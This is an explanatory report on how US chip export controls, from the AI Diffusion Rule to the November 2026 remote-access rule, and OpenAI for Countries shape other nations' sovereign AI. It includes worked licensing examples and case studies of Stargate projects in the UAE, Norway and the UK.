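# US policy towards other countries' sovereign AI, from the AI Diffusion Rule to OpenAI for Countries

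## What countries want from sovereign AI, and what the United States controls

Sovereign AI is a country's ability to build, run and govern artificial intelligence on its own terms. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava et al., 2026) traces the idea's spread to November 2023, when Jensen Huang, head of the American chip designer Nvidia, told a Paris audience that every country needs to build its own. Most governments that took up the idea buy the parts from American companies: chips from Nvidia, cloud services from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, and often models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The United States therefore has a large say in how much control other countries can get, and it has used that position in different ways. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted countries into three groups for access to AI chips. The Trump administration announced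 in May that it would not enforce the rule, and in July it ordered a programme to promote packages of American AI technology abroad. Since May 2025, OpenAI has also run OpenAI for Countries in coordination with the US government, with partnerships that include data centres under the company's Stargate name.

### What there is to control

An AI service needs several layers of technology, together known as the AI stack: chips and servers, data centres and cloud, data, models, security and applications. Control means something different at each layer. For chips, it could mean designing and making them at home, or only having a supply that nobody will cut off. Control of a data centre depends on who owns the building, who runs the machines and which country's courts can give orders to the owner and operator. Control of data depends on where the data are stored and who holds the encryption keys.

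Governments have more choice over models. They can develop their own, as Singapore did with SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages described in a survey of national strategies by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters the developer has published, and keep the copy. Or they can rent a closed model, whose parameters the developer keeps private. At the top of the stack, control depends mostly on who vets the system for security and who writes the software that officials and citizens use.

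Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026) contrasts a hard meaning of sovereignty, in which every component of a country's AI is domestic, with a soft one, in which the government keeps some strategic control over its dependencies. *Is AI sovereignty possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, finds the hard version out of reach for almost every country. Both institutions take money from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell into this market, but the Stanford paper reaches much the same conclusion. The current debate is about partial control, where "sovereign" can mean at least three things: a data centre on national soil, national ownership, or the ability to keep running if a foreign supplier or government withdraws.

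### One data centre, tested three ways

A government might host a data centre that uses Nvidia chips and is run by an American cloud company, while its ministries use AI assistants built on a closed American model.

This is sovereign AI if judged by location. Local inspectors can enter the site, local courts can order the operator to hand over records, and the data can stay in the country.

Computing infrastructure run by an American company is not sovereign if sovereignty is judged by ownership. The company is subject to American law wherever its machines are, and the CLOUD Act lets US authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that, by promising this, the companies in effect admit that American jurisdiction still applies.

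Whether the centre would keep running depends on who withdraws. If Washington stops chip exports, the installed chips keep working, but the government cannot expand the centre or replace what breaks, and the centre slowly falls behind. If the operator leaves, the country still has the servers but needs people and software to run them. If the model's developer ends the contract, the assistants stop working, because the ministries have no copy of the model that they are allowed to run themselves.

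Some of these weaknesses are easier to fix than others, though none of the fixes described here changes where the chips come from. A country that keeps an open-weight model on local disks no longer depends on the developer's goodwill, whatever the developer's nationality. Using a local operator weakens the American legal claim. In France, for example, the defence company Thales controls S3NS, which runs a cloud built on Google's technology. The big cloud companies also sell versions of their services for defence work that are disconnected from their global networks, though doubts remain about how complete the disconnection is.

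*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) similarly separates computing power by territory, by the nationality of the data centre's owner and by the nationality of the chip vendor. It surveyed nine cloud providers with about 70 percent of the world market. Most countries did not even have these providers' AI chips on their territory. Of the 225 cloud regions (clusters of linked data centres) surveyed, 132 had AI chips, and those were in just 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*.

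American companies operate many of the data centres that other countries do have. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compiled public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but these made up 48 percent of total investment value. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share of value was 56 percent. Domestic companies accounted for 11 percent of total value and Chinese companies for 5 percent. These figures are rough because investment value is only a proxy for computing power, the data end in the third quarter of 2024, and projects worth 36 percent of the total had no identifiable operator. Excluding those projects raises the American share of value to three-quarters.

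### Two national programmes

Countries' aims for sovereign AI can differ widely, as Canada and Saudi Arabia show. Canada's C$2 billion strategy, which TrendAI's *Building Sovereign AI* discusses alongside the Saudi effort, is meant to give Canadian researchers and companies computing power at home. Applications for its public infrastructure programme closed on 1 June 2026, and the government launched a new national strategy, AI for All, three days later, according to New Space Economy's *What Does Sovereign AI Mean* (2026). Canada's approach is aimed more at sparing Canadians from waiting for foreign capacity than at dominating the industry.

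Saudi Arabia wants to be an AI supplier. Its sovereign wealth fund launched HUMAIN, a company that aims to work at every layer of the stack. *The Sovereign AI Stack* (Perera, 2026) reports that the first phase of HUMAIN's purchases from Nvidia comes to 18,000 GB300 chips, with plans for far more over five years. HUMAIN does well on national ownership, which Canada's programme treats as less urgent. But a business that depends on tens of thousands of imported chips is more exposed to changes in US policy than a modest national reserve is. Chips for a Saudi company also need an individual licence under US law, while chips for a Canadian one normally do not.

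### What Washington can withhold, and by what law

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, the legal authority to list sensitive goods and require a licence to export them. The detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations, cover the first shipment from the United States, later shipments between foreign countries, and transfers between companies within a foreign country. BIS reviews licence applications with a presumption of approval, with a presumption of denial, or case by case, depending on the item and the buyer.

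The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also change the rules quickly. The act exempts it from the usual duty to publish a proposal and wait for comments, and *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) took effect the day it was published. A government planning a data centre over five years therefore can't count on advance notice of a change.

Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, and many never enter the United States on their way to a buyer, but the foreign direct product rule still brings them under American law. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made item is subject to the regulations if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant, or a major component of a plant, that is itself such a product. A chip made in Taiwan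 for a customer in Kazakhstan can therefore fall under American jurisdiction because American software helped to design it, or because some of the factory's essential machines derive from American technology. The exporter must then determine whether the chip needs a licence for that buyer and use. Kazakhstan's first supercomputer faced long delays over American controls on Nvidia chips.

The older *de minimis* test measures what share of a product is controlled American content, as TIMEWELL (2026), a Japanese business adviser, explains. The foreign direct product rule can also cover a chip with no American parts, because the chip can still be the direct product of American technology. A manufacturer therefore cannot avoid the rule just by buying its components elsewhere. It would need different design software and machines.

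The current reach of the controls dates from 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule but kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Licences are now required for three of BIS's country groups, which include China, Russia and the Gulf states, and for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though qualifying American-owned buyers in those five countries are excluded. The rule also abolished the AI Diffusion Rule's control on the parameters of closed models. For most governments, access to an American model therefore depends more on a contract with the company than on export licensing.

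Chips already installed are harder to control. In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), BIS told legitimate data centre operators that they need not stop using their chips "until further notice". The November rule is stricter for data centres that already supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, giving them 90 days to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future exports. Washington has leverage over existing data centres largely because their owners will want more chips.

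### How the rules measure a chip

BIS sorts chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies by 2 because each step contains two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip works on. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The calculation excludes gains from skipping zeros in the data.

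Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or 989.5 trillion multiply-and-add steps. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 989.5 × 8, or about 15,800. Its TPP is the same at 16 bits, because the chip runs at half the speed on numbers twice as long. The B200, from the Blackwell generation that Nvidia has been installing in national telecom companies' data centres, performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 2 × 2,250 × 8, or about 36,000.

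The H100 and B200 are both far above 4,800 total processing performance (TPP), the level at which a chip enters the strictest category. In January 2026, BIS began to consider sales to China case by case for chips below 21,000 TPP. Nvidia's H200, which has the H100's processing power and more memory, falls below that threshold, while the B200 is well above it. The November rule applies to data centres that provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 760 H100s but only 333 B200s, so the limit allows fewer chips with each new generation.

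### From 2022 to 2024

The controls began with China. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted advanced chips, the equipment for making them, parts for that equipment and design software. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) recounts that the United States and its allies held a clear lead in all four. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote the chip thresholds, and from November 2023 the licence requirement also applied to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. In October 2024 BIS opened a scheme to vet foreign data centres in advance. That December it added controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment, along with further foreign direct product rules.

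### The American dilemma, and the Chinese alternative

If the United States refuses to supply a country, it may turn to China. Zhipu AI, a Chinese model developer, already offers foreign governments what it calls sovereign infrastructure, which runs Chinese models on hardware at the customer's own site. According to CSET, such systems can run locally in Malaysia, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Kenya, but still leave those countries dependent on Chinese technology. American companies would also lose sales. Meinhardt and colleagues cite an estimate that sovereign AI brings Nvidia about $30 billion, or 14 percent of its revenue.

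Unrestricted chip exports also carry risks. BIS has accused Chinese companies of buying controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries without restrictions, and others have rented computing power from data centres outside China, as Gibson Dunn describes. Even if no chips are diverted, a large cluster abroad puts computing power on another government's territory. The United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power and China has 15 percent, according to CSET, and some in Washington would rather not reduce that lead.

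How harmful a refusal would be depends on how good the Chinese products are, and the models are very good. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap grows between releases; Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

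Kimi is also cheap. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot's own service costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5, a leading model from the American company Anthropic. On the tests he cites, only Opus 5.5 scored higher at the time. A three-month lag hardly matters for translating documents or answering citizens' questions, but it could matter a good deal in cyber defence, where an attacker may have the newer model.

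Chinese chips are a weaker substitute for American ones. According to Huawei's published figures, the Ascend 910C, its main AI chip in 2025, performs roughly 750 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That gives it a TPP of about 12,000, three-quarters that of an H100 and a third that of a B200. TPP doesn't account for memory, software or the number of chips Huawei can deliver. Buyers who have built everything on Nvidia's software would also have to rewrite much of their code to switch. In May 2025 BIS warned that using certain Ascend chips anywhere could violate American export controls, with penalties up to imprisonment, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. For most governments the realistic alternative to a fully American system is a Chinese open-weight model running on American chips, and exporting those chips to many of them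 still requires a licence from Washington.

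## The AI Diffusion Rule and the chip licensing that followed it

The Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. Until then, the United States had required licences mainly for exports of advanced AI chips to China and to countries that might pass them on to China. The rule extended the requirement to every country. Exceptions and quotas still allowed most of the trade, on terms that depended on the buyer's country, parent company and order size.

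### How the rule worked

Eighteen partners had the best terms: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and eleven other European countries. A company located in one of them could import chips without a licence if its ultimate parent was also based in one of them or in the United States, so the German subsidiary of a Brazilian company was not eligible. An eligible company first had to certify that it would not pass the chips on to outsiders, or rent them to outsiders for training the most advanced models.

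China and 21 other countries under American arms embargoes, along with Macau, faced the strictest terms. BIS would apply a presumption of denial to any application from them, and to any application for their companies' data centres elsewhere.

All remaining countries, including Poland, Switzerland, Israel, India, Brazil and the Gulf states, fell into a middle group. The rule (BIS, 2025) capped each of them at 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or 50,000 H100s at about 15,800 TPP each. BIS would presume approval until the chips licensed to a country since the start of 2025 reached the cap, and would then refuse further licences. A government could get up to double that amount by signing an agreement with Washington that aligned its export controls, clean energy and technology security with American policy.

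Small orders were exempt from the caps. Each buyer outside the embargoed countries could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The White House expected the overwhelming majority of orders, especially from universities and hospitals, to fall below that limit.

Large data centre companies could also ask BIS to vet them in advance as validated end users, a status with two versions:

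- **National validated end users** could come from any country outside the embargoed group. The status covered one country at a time, with a ceiling that rose from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to about 5.06 billion in 2027.
- **Universal validated end users** had to be based in the United States or one of the 18 partners. One authorisation covered every country outside the embargoed group, and there was no fixed ceiling. Instead, a company could place at most 25 percent of its total AI computing power in middle-group countries, and at most 7 percent in any one of them. American companies also had to keep at least half of their total in the United States.

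Chips sent to either kind of company did not count against the host country's cap, as BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains.

The rule also restricted exports of the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That was roughly double the computation used to train the most advanced models of the day, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), so the control did not affect any existing model. BIS would apply a presumption of denial to license applications for recipients based outside the United States and the 18 partners. Open-weight models were exempt, and the threshold would rise to the amount of computation needed to match the best of them. Renting access to a closed model over the internet stayed legal. The control also covered models trained abroad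 on American-controlled chips, so if a middle-group country had trained its own large closed model on those chips, the model would have been subject to American export rules.

### A worked example: 60,000 chips

Suppose a company based in a middle-group country wants 60,000 H100s for a national data centre. Together the chips have about 948 million TPP. The table shows how each legal route would apply to that order.

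| Route | Limit | Limit in H100s | Does the order fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner exception | No limit, but closed to middle-group buyers | – | No |
| Small-order exception | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | 1,700 | No |
| Ordinary licence | 790 million TPP per country, 2025–2027 | 50,000 | No |
| Ordinary licence, after an agreement with Washington | Up to 1.58 billion TPP per country | 100,000 | Yes, if enough of the cap is left |
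| National validated end user | 949.5 million TPP in the second quarter of 2025, rising to 5.06 billion | 60,100, rising to 320,500 | Yes, from the second quarter of 2025 |
| Renting from a universal validated end user | 7 percent of the cloud company's total | Varies by company | Yes, if the company has about 857,000 H100s or the equivalent |

The buyer could not avoid the small-order limit by splitting its purchase among subsidiaries, because BIS counted orders from all companies with the same ultimate parent together. At the limit of 1,700 chips a year, the order would take about 35 years to fill. An application for an ordinary licence would fail even if no one else in the country had bought any chips, because the order exceeds the national cap by 10,000 H100s.

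An agreement with Washington would make room for the order, but the order would leave only 40,000 H100s for everyone else in the country until the end of 2027. The buyer's government would first have to negotiate that agreement, and BIS listed no countries as having one when it published the rule.

National validated status would allow the purchase from the second quarter of 2025, leaving room for fewer than 100 more chips. The status required an annual outside audit against American government security standards, and the buyer had to remove Chinese AI chips and advanced networking equipment from its supply chain. It also had to give BIS a list of its customers and show that it could prove the chips had stayed in the country, for example by timing signals to nearby secure servers. BIS's guidelines called for an arrangement between the two governments, and if either side ended it, the company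 could lose its status.

American cloud companies had an easier route. They faced most of the same security conditions, but one authorisation covered their data centres in every permitted country. BIS aimed to decide on complete applications within 30 days, and it did not ask these companies for customer lists. They had to give 180 days' notice of a new site but did not have to apply again. Companies from the 18 partners could apply on the same terms, but the limits were percentages, so they favoured companies that already had large numbers of chips. A European company with 100,000 H100s could have placed 7,000 of them in the buyer's country. The White House estimated that the largest American companies could place hundreds of thousands of chips there.

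A national data centre was therefore possible in 2025, most simply if an American company owned the chips and rented them out. Both kinds of validated company also needed BIS's permission to train a model above the control threshold in a middle-group country, or for a customer based in one. They could, however, fine-tune such a model with up to a quarter of the computation used to train it, and run it for local users. Under these terms, a government could have had AI services at home, but it would have needed the US government's permission to develop its own frontier model, whichever kind of validated company held the chips.

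### The case for the rule and the objections

The White House warned that powerful AI could help hostile states develop weapons of mass destruction, attack computer networks and carry out mass surveillance. For commercial reasons, it also wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails". The caps were meant to serve both aims by keeping the largest clusters in the United States and close partner countries, while giving other governments a reason to adopt American security standards. BIS added that a three-year schedule would make access to chips more predictable.

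Nvidia attacked the rule on the day it came out. Ned Finkle, its vice-president for government affairs, called it misguided and complained that officials had drafted it in secret. He argued that it would weaken American competitiveness and that it covered technology already common in gaming PCs. The gaming argument was weak, because a separate exception let companies ship chips not meant for data centres to any country outside the embargoed group without a licence. The competitiveness argument was stronger, though Nvidia also had a lot of revenue at stake. The White House could reply that few orders were large enough for the caps to matter, but national AI programmes were among the customers most likely to place such orders, and the United States most wanted to keep them away from Chinese suppliers. It is uncertain whether they would have switched, since Chinese chips were a poor substitute.

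Governments in the middle group objected to their rank as well as to the limits. The group included 17 of the European Union's 27 members, among them Poland, a NATO ally. Poland protested, and the European Commission responded that the EU should be able to buy American AI chips without limits. The division was awkward for a single market because a German company could import chips freely for a site in Germany but not for one in Poland. The cap also did not vary with a country's size, so India had the same allowance as Malta.

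Defenders of the rule could point out that 50,000 H100s was a generous allowance for most countries in 2025, and that a government could double it by signing an agreement. This answers the complaint that the caps were too low better than the complaint that the rule ranked countries, since Poland would have had to negotiate for part of what Germany received automatically. BIS never enforced the caps, so there is no evidence of how many countries would have reached them or signed agreements to raise them.

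### The rule's two endings

On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Many accounts treat this as the end of the rule. BIS argued that the rule would have burdened American companies and relegated dozens of countries to second-tier status. Companies had been due to start complying on 15 May, with some security requirements following in January 2026.

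The rule had formally taken effect in January 2025, and BIS had made some of its licence exceptions available immediately. The announcement did not remove the rule's text, which stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Morrison Foerster notes that companies could not be sure during that time whether the parts that restated older BIS guidance still applied. BIS formally removed most of the rule on 19 November 2026.

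The worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule survived, as did an exception for chip manufacturing. The exception allows private companies outside the embargoed countries to receive advanced chips so they can develop, make or store them on the way to a permitted customer. Without such an exception, a licence requirement for a country with chip factories could also delay chips that were only passing through.

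### The search for a replacement

In May 2025, BIS promised a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule. In the meantime, the US government dealt separately with some large buyers, including the United Arab Emirates, which reached an agreement that month.

A draft replacement that circulated in early 2026 had thresholds at 1,000, 100,000 and 200,000 chips, and officials considered making investment in the United States a condition for some exports. The top threshold was four times the number of H100s that the AI Diffusion Rule's basic cap allowed a whole country over three years, and newer chips would have made the difference in computing power even larger.

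Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a government could get more chips by making security commitments. The draft's investment condition would have required money as well, putting a Gulf state with a large sovereign wealth fund in a much better position than a poorer country with the same security record. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on 13 March 2026, and the AI Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for another eight months.

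### The November 2026 rule

The next attempt followed a smuggling scandal. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, allegedly funnelled more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through subsidiaries in the region. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Commerce Department was also under pressure over reports that it had ignored smuggling (*US to curb China's access to AI chips*, The Straits Times, 2026).

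BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that they had never before seen a BIS rule written by anyone outside the bureau. It is now less obvious which office in Washington a foreign government should talk to when negotiating access.

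The rule extended licensing requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. Exporters that use the rule's exclusion for American-owned buyers in those countries must report the shipments.

The licensing rules for the buyer of 60,000 H100s would now depend on its country. A Polish company's location would no longer trigger a licence requirement. A Malaysian company would need a licence, while an American cloud company could bring the same chips to a neighbouring site under the exclusion. Companies from close partners are worse off in these five countries than they were under the AI Diffusion Rule. A Japanese or German cloud company could have sought universal validated status under that rule, but the new exclusion covers only companies headquartered in the United States.

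A second part of the rule requires a licence for chips going to any data centre in the world that supplies more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. This applies even in countries where location alone would not trigger a licence requirement. The threshold, about 760 H100s, is less than half of what the small-order exception would have let a single buyer import each year.

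The limit is hard to avoid by dividing up the work, because BIS counts linked data centres together and treats a Singaporean subsidiary as Chinese if its ultimate parent is in China. The requirement also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers above the threshold after its chips have arrived, even if their current holder had no part in the original sale. This part of the rule is unlikely to affect a data centre that serves only its own country's ministries, but one that relies on Chinese tenants to cover its costs may have to choose between keeping them and getting more chips.

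John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the measure in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as an important step in protecting America's lead. The details may still change, as BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the 12 million TPP threshold and how BIS adds up linked sites.

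### Reactions in the five countries

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Mustaffa (2026) reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that projects that depend on demand from Chinese firms are now at risk. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centres to comply with the US rules and promised to inform all 117 approved projects of the requirements. He also asked Washington to clarify the licensing process and the rules on serving third parties, and said Malaysia had not yet received evidence of tenants re-exporting chips illegally.

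On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said Malaysia would accept a condition that chips made there by American companies go only to the United States, but would reject similar restrictions on Chinese and other foreign companies, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He presented this as the current state of negotiations with Washington, and told parliament that Malaysia had no other choice if it wanted to advance its semiconductor industry. The condition concerns chips made in Malaysia, whereas the November rule's licences concern chips sent there, so his statement does not settle how Malaysian data centres will get their chips.

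Singapore defended its reputation as a trusted business hub and said it did not condone companies using their links with the country to evade other countries' laws. It also approached the US government directly, and by 18 November the two had agreed to follow up on arrangements for continued "trusted access" to American technology, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026).

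Thailand's vice-minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the country was prepared for the rule, did not want to be a transit point for chips bound for China, and would examine data centres more closely. Indonesia was reviewing the rule and asking companies how it might affect investment. Earlier in the year, its officials had raided Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary in an inquiry requested by the FBI and found server racks without the expected chips.

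*Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (Jornal de Brasília, 2026) reports that Brazil's government was also assessing the impact. *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil* (Queiroz, 2026) says the licence requirement could affect the federal government's planned purchase of a supercomputer, as well as private data centres encouraged by a national programme called Redata. Brazil can still buy the chips if the US grants licences, which even the government's own supercomputer may now need.

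## OpenAI for Countries

OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries on 7 May 2025, six days before BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The programme is a commercial offer and has no statutory basis. OpenAI chooses its partners, negotiates with each separately and can change its mind, as it did with the British government in April 2026. American export law still applies to the chips, so OpenAI cannot promise a country hardware that BIS refuses to license.

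### What OpenAI offered and what it asked for

OpenAI (2025) said it would help partner countries build data centres within their borders, which would support "the sovereignty of a country's data" and let local organisations adapt AI to their own data privately. It would give citizens a version of ChatGPT suited to their language and culture, for uses such as health care, education and public services. It would also keep improving the security of its models, including the physical protection of the data centres that run them, and help raise a national fund for start-ups, using its own money and local capital.

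In return, partner countries would invest in expanding Stargate around the world, and so in what OpenAI called "continued US-led AI leadership". The start-up fund also needed local money. OpenAI left the terms that matter most for sovereignty to later negotiation: who would own a data centre, and how much of its capacity the host country could use. In the first phase, OpenAI aimed to "pursue" ten projects with countries or regions, but set no deadline.

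OpenAI promised to do all this in coordination with the US government, without saying whether Washington could veto a partner. In practice, this coordination has varied by country. The project in the United Arab Emirates grew out of an agreement between the US and Emirati governments and needed American export licences. The British project was part of a set of technology deals timed for President Trump's visit in September 2025. OpenAI announced the Norwegian project with two European companies and did not mention any role for the US government.

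### Stargate UAE

The first partnership, with the United Arab Emirates, is also the largest. During Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the US and UAE governments announced the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership framework and a 5-gigawatt AI campus, beginning with a 1-gigawatt data centre. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Emirati AI company G42 would lead a consortium with American partners to build and invest in the campus. A week later, OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced a 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts expected in 2026.

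G42 is building the cluster, and the partners plan for OpenAI and Oracle, an American cloud company, to operate it. Nvidia supplies the chips and Cisco the networking and security equipment. The Japanese investor SoftBank is also a partner. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42.

In return for access, the Emirates agreed to cut their AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's American data centres, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump enlists OpenAI to help launch first installment of Stargate Project* describes the investment as matching the Abu Dhabi project dollar for dollar. The 1-gigawatt cluster is expected to cost $30 billion, so a full match would bring about another $30 billion to the United States. Few governments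 could afford such terms. The draft chip rule that the Commerce Department withdrew in March 2026 might have extended a similar condition to other large buyers.

The agreement did not authorise any exports. In November 2025, six months after the announcement, the Commerce Department said it had authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. OpenAI planned 230 megawatts for 100,000 chips in Norway. At that ratio, the 200-megawatt first phase would power about 87,000 chips, so the chips authorised for G42 would fill roughly 40 percent of that phase and 8 percent of the full gigawatt. The remaining chips would need separate licences, whether G42 or an American partner bought them.

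The Emirates have most control at the bottom of the stack, over the site and its power supply, and at the top, over how their own agencies use AI:

| Layer | Who controls it at Stargate UAE |
|---|---|
| Chips and servers | Nvidia supplies them, and BIS decides how many may come |
| Data centres and cloud | G42 builds the site; OpenAI and Oracle run the computing |
| Data | The UAE can keep data in the country, but American companies run the systems that process them |
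| Models | OpenAI |
| Security | The UAE defends the site; American companies secure the network and the models |
| Applications | Emirati agencies and companies choose what to use and build, within OpenAI's terms |

OpenAI said the partnership also made the UAE "the first country in the world to enable ChatGPT nationwide". People there could already sign up for ChatGPT, and OpenAI's announcement did not promise them free subscriptions, so it is unclear what this added. The computing power matters more to Abu Dhabi's plans. OpenAI said the cluster could serve users within 2,000 miles, an area with up to half the world's population. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has presented AI services as a possible export business, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). Like Saudi Arabia, the UAE wants to be a supplier, although much of what it would sell is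 an American company's product.

War has since complicated the plan. In March 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target in a video that showed a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

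Reuters' sources said the Emirates would probably spread the rest of the campus across the country and were considering underground sites, air defences and, for the most sensitive data, facilities inside mountains. The sources expected the first phase to go ahead with extra protection. G42 said work was progressing as planned. On 17 November, IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), a newswire release, still described the first 200 megawatts as "supposed to be live this year".

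### Norway: a new tenant

In July 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* announced a 230-megawatt data centre near Narvik, in Arctic Norway, with a target of 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. Nscale, a British cloud company, would build it and own it in equal shares with Aker, a Norwegian industrial group. OpenAI would be "an initial offtaker", one of the first customers to rent capacity. Norwegian start-ups and researchers would get priority access, and the owners would offer surplus capacity to users elsewhere in northern Europe.

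OpenAI negotiated with Nscale to rent capacity at the site but never signed a contract, as Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reported in April. Microsoft, which had already committed $6.2 billion to the site, agreed to rent another 30,000 chips there. OpenAI had wanted about half of the site, according to a source cited by Quartz (2026), and now plans to get computing power there through Microsoft, which lets it draw on the $250 billion it has already committed to Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI therefore says it is "moving ahead" in Norway, and it may well use the chips, but as Microsoft's customer. The Stargate name seems to have been dropped.

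Construction is also behind schedule. Microsoft's rental of the additional chips starts in 2027, according to ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*. Fenstad's *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* (2026) reported that in September the contractor Hent had contracts for three buildings totalling 100 megawatts, less than half the original plan, and expected to finish them in 2027. Nscale had about 25,000 chips active across all its sites on 31 August, according to a stock-market filing described in EconoTimes' *Nscale’s Active Contract Value Trails Contract Total as Norway Site Slips* (2026). That is a quarter of the number OpenAI had announced for Narvik alone.

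Norwegian authorities have some power over the project. The energy regulator, NVE, found that Nscale had begun building without a required study of how to use the waste heat, and threatened fines if it did not receive one by 15 November. Teknisk Ukeblad's *NVE gir Nscale varsel om tvangsmulkt* (2026) also puts the site's grid allocation at 230 megawatts, with a possible increase to 290 in total, whereas OpenAI had spoken of adding 290 megawatts to the first 230.

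### The United Kingdom: a paused project

The British plan was much smaller. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) said the company would "explore" renting up to 8,000 chips from Nscale in the first quarter of 2026, and possibly 31,000 over time. The chips would be spread across several sites, including Cobalt Park in north-east England. OpenAI made its clearest claim about sovereignty in this announcement, saying its models would run on British computing power for uses "where jurisdiction matters", such as critical public services, finance and national security.

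On 9 April 2026, OpenAI paused Stargate UK, saying it would go ahead when conditions such as regulation and energy costs allowed long-term investment. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) notes that the company was also cutting its spending before a planned stock-market listing. Both explanations are plausible, but OpenAI could have foreseen British energy prices, and it also failed to complete its deal in Norway, where power is cheap.

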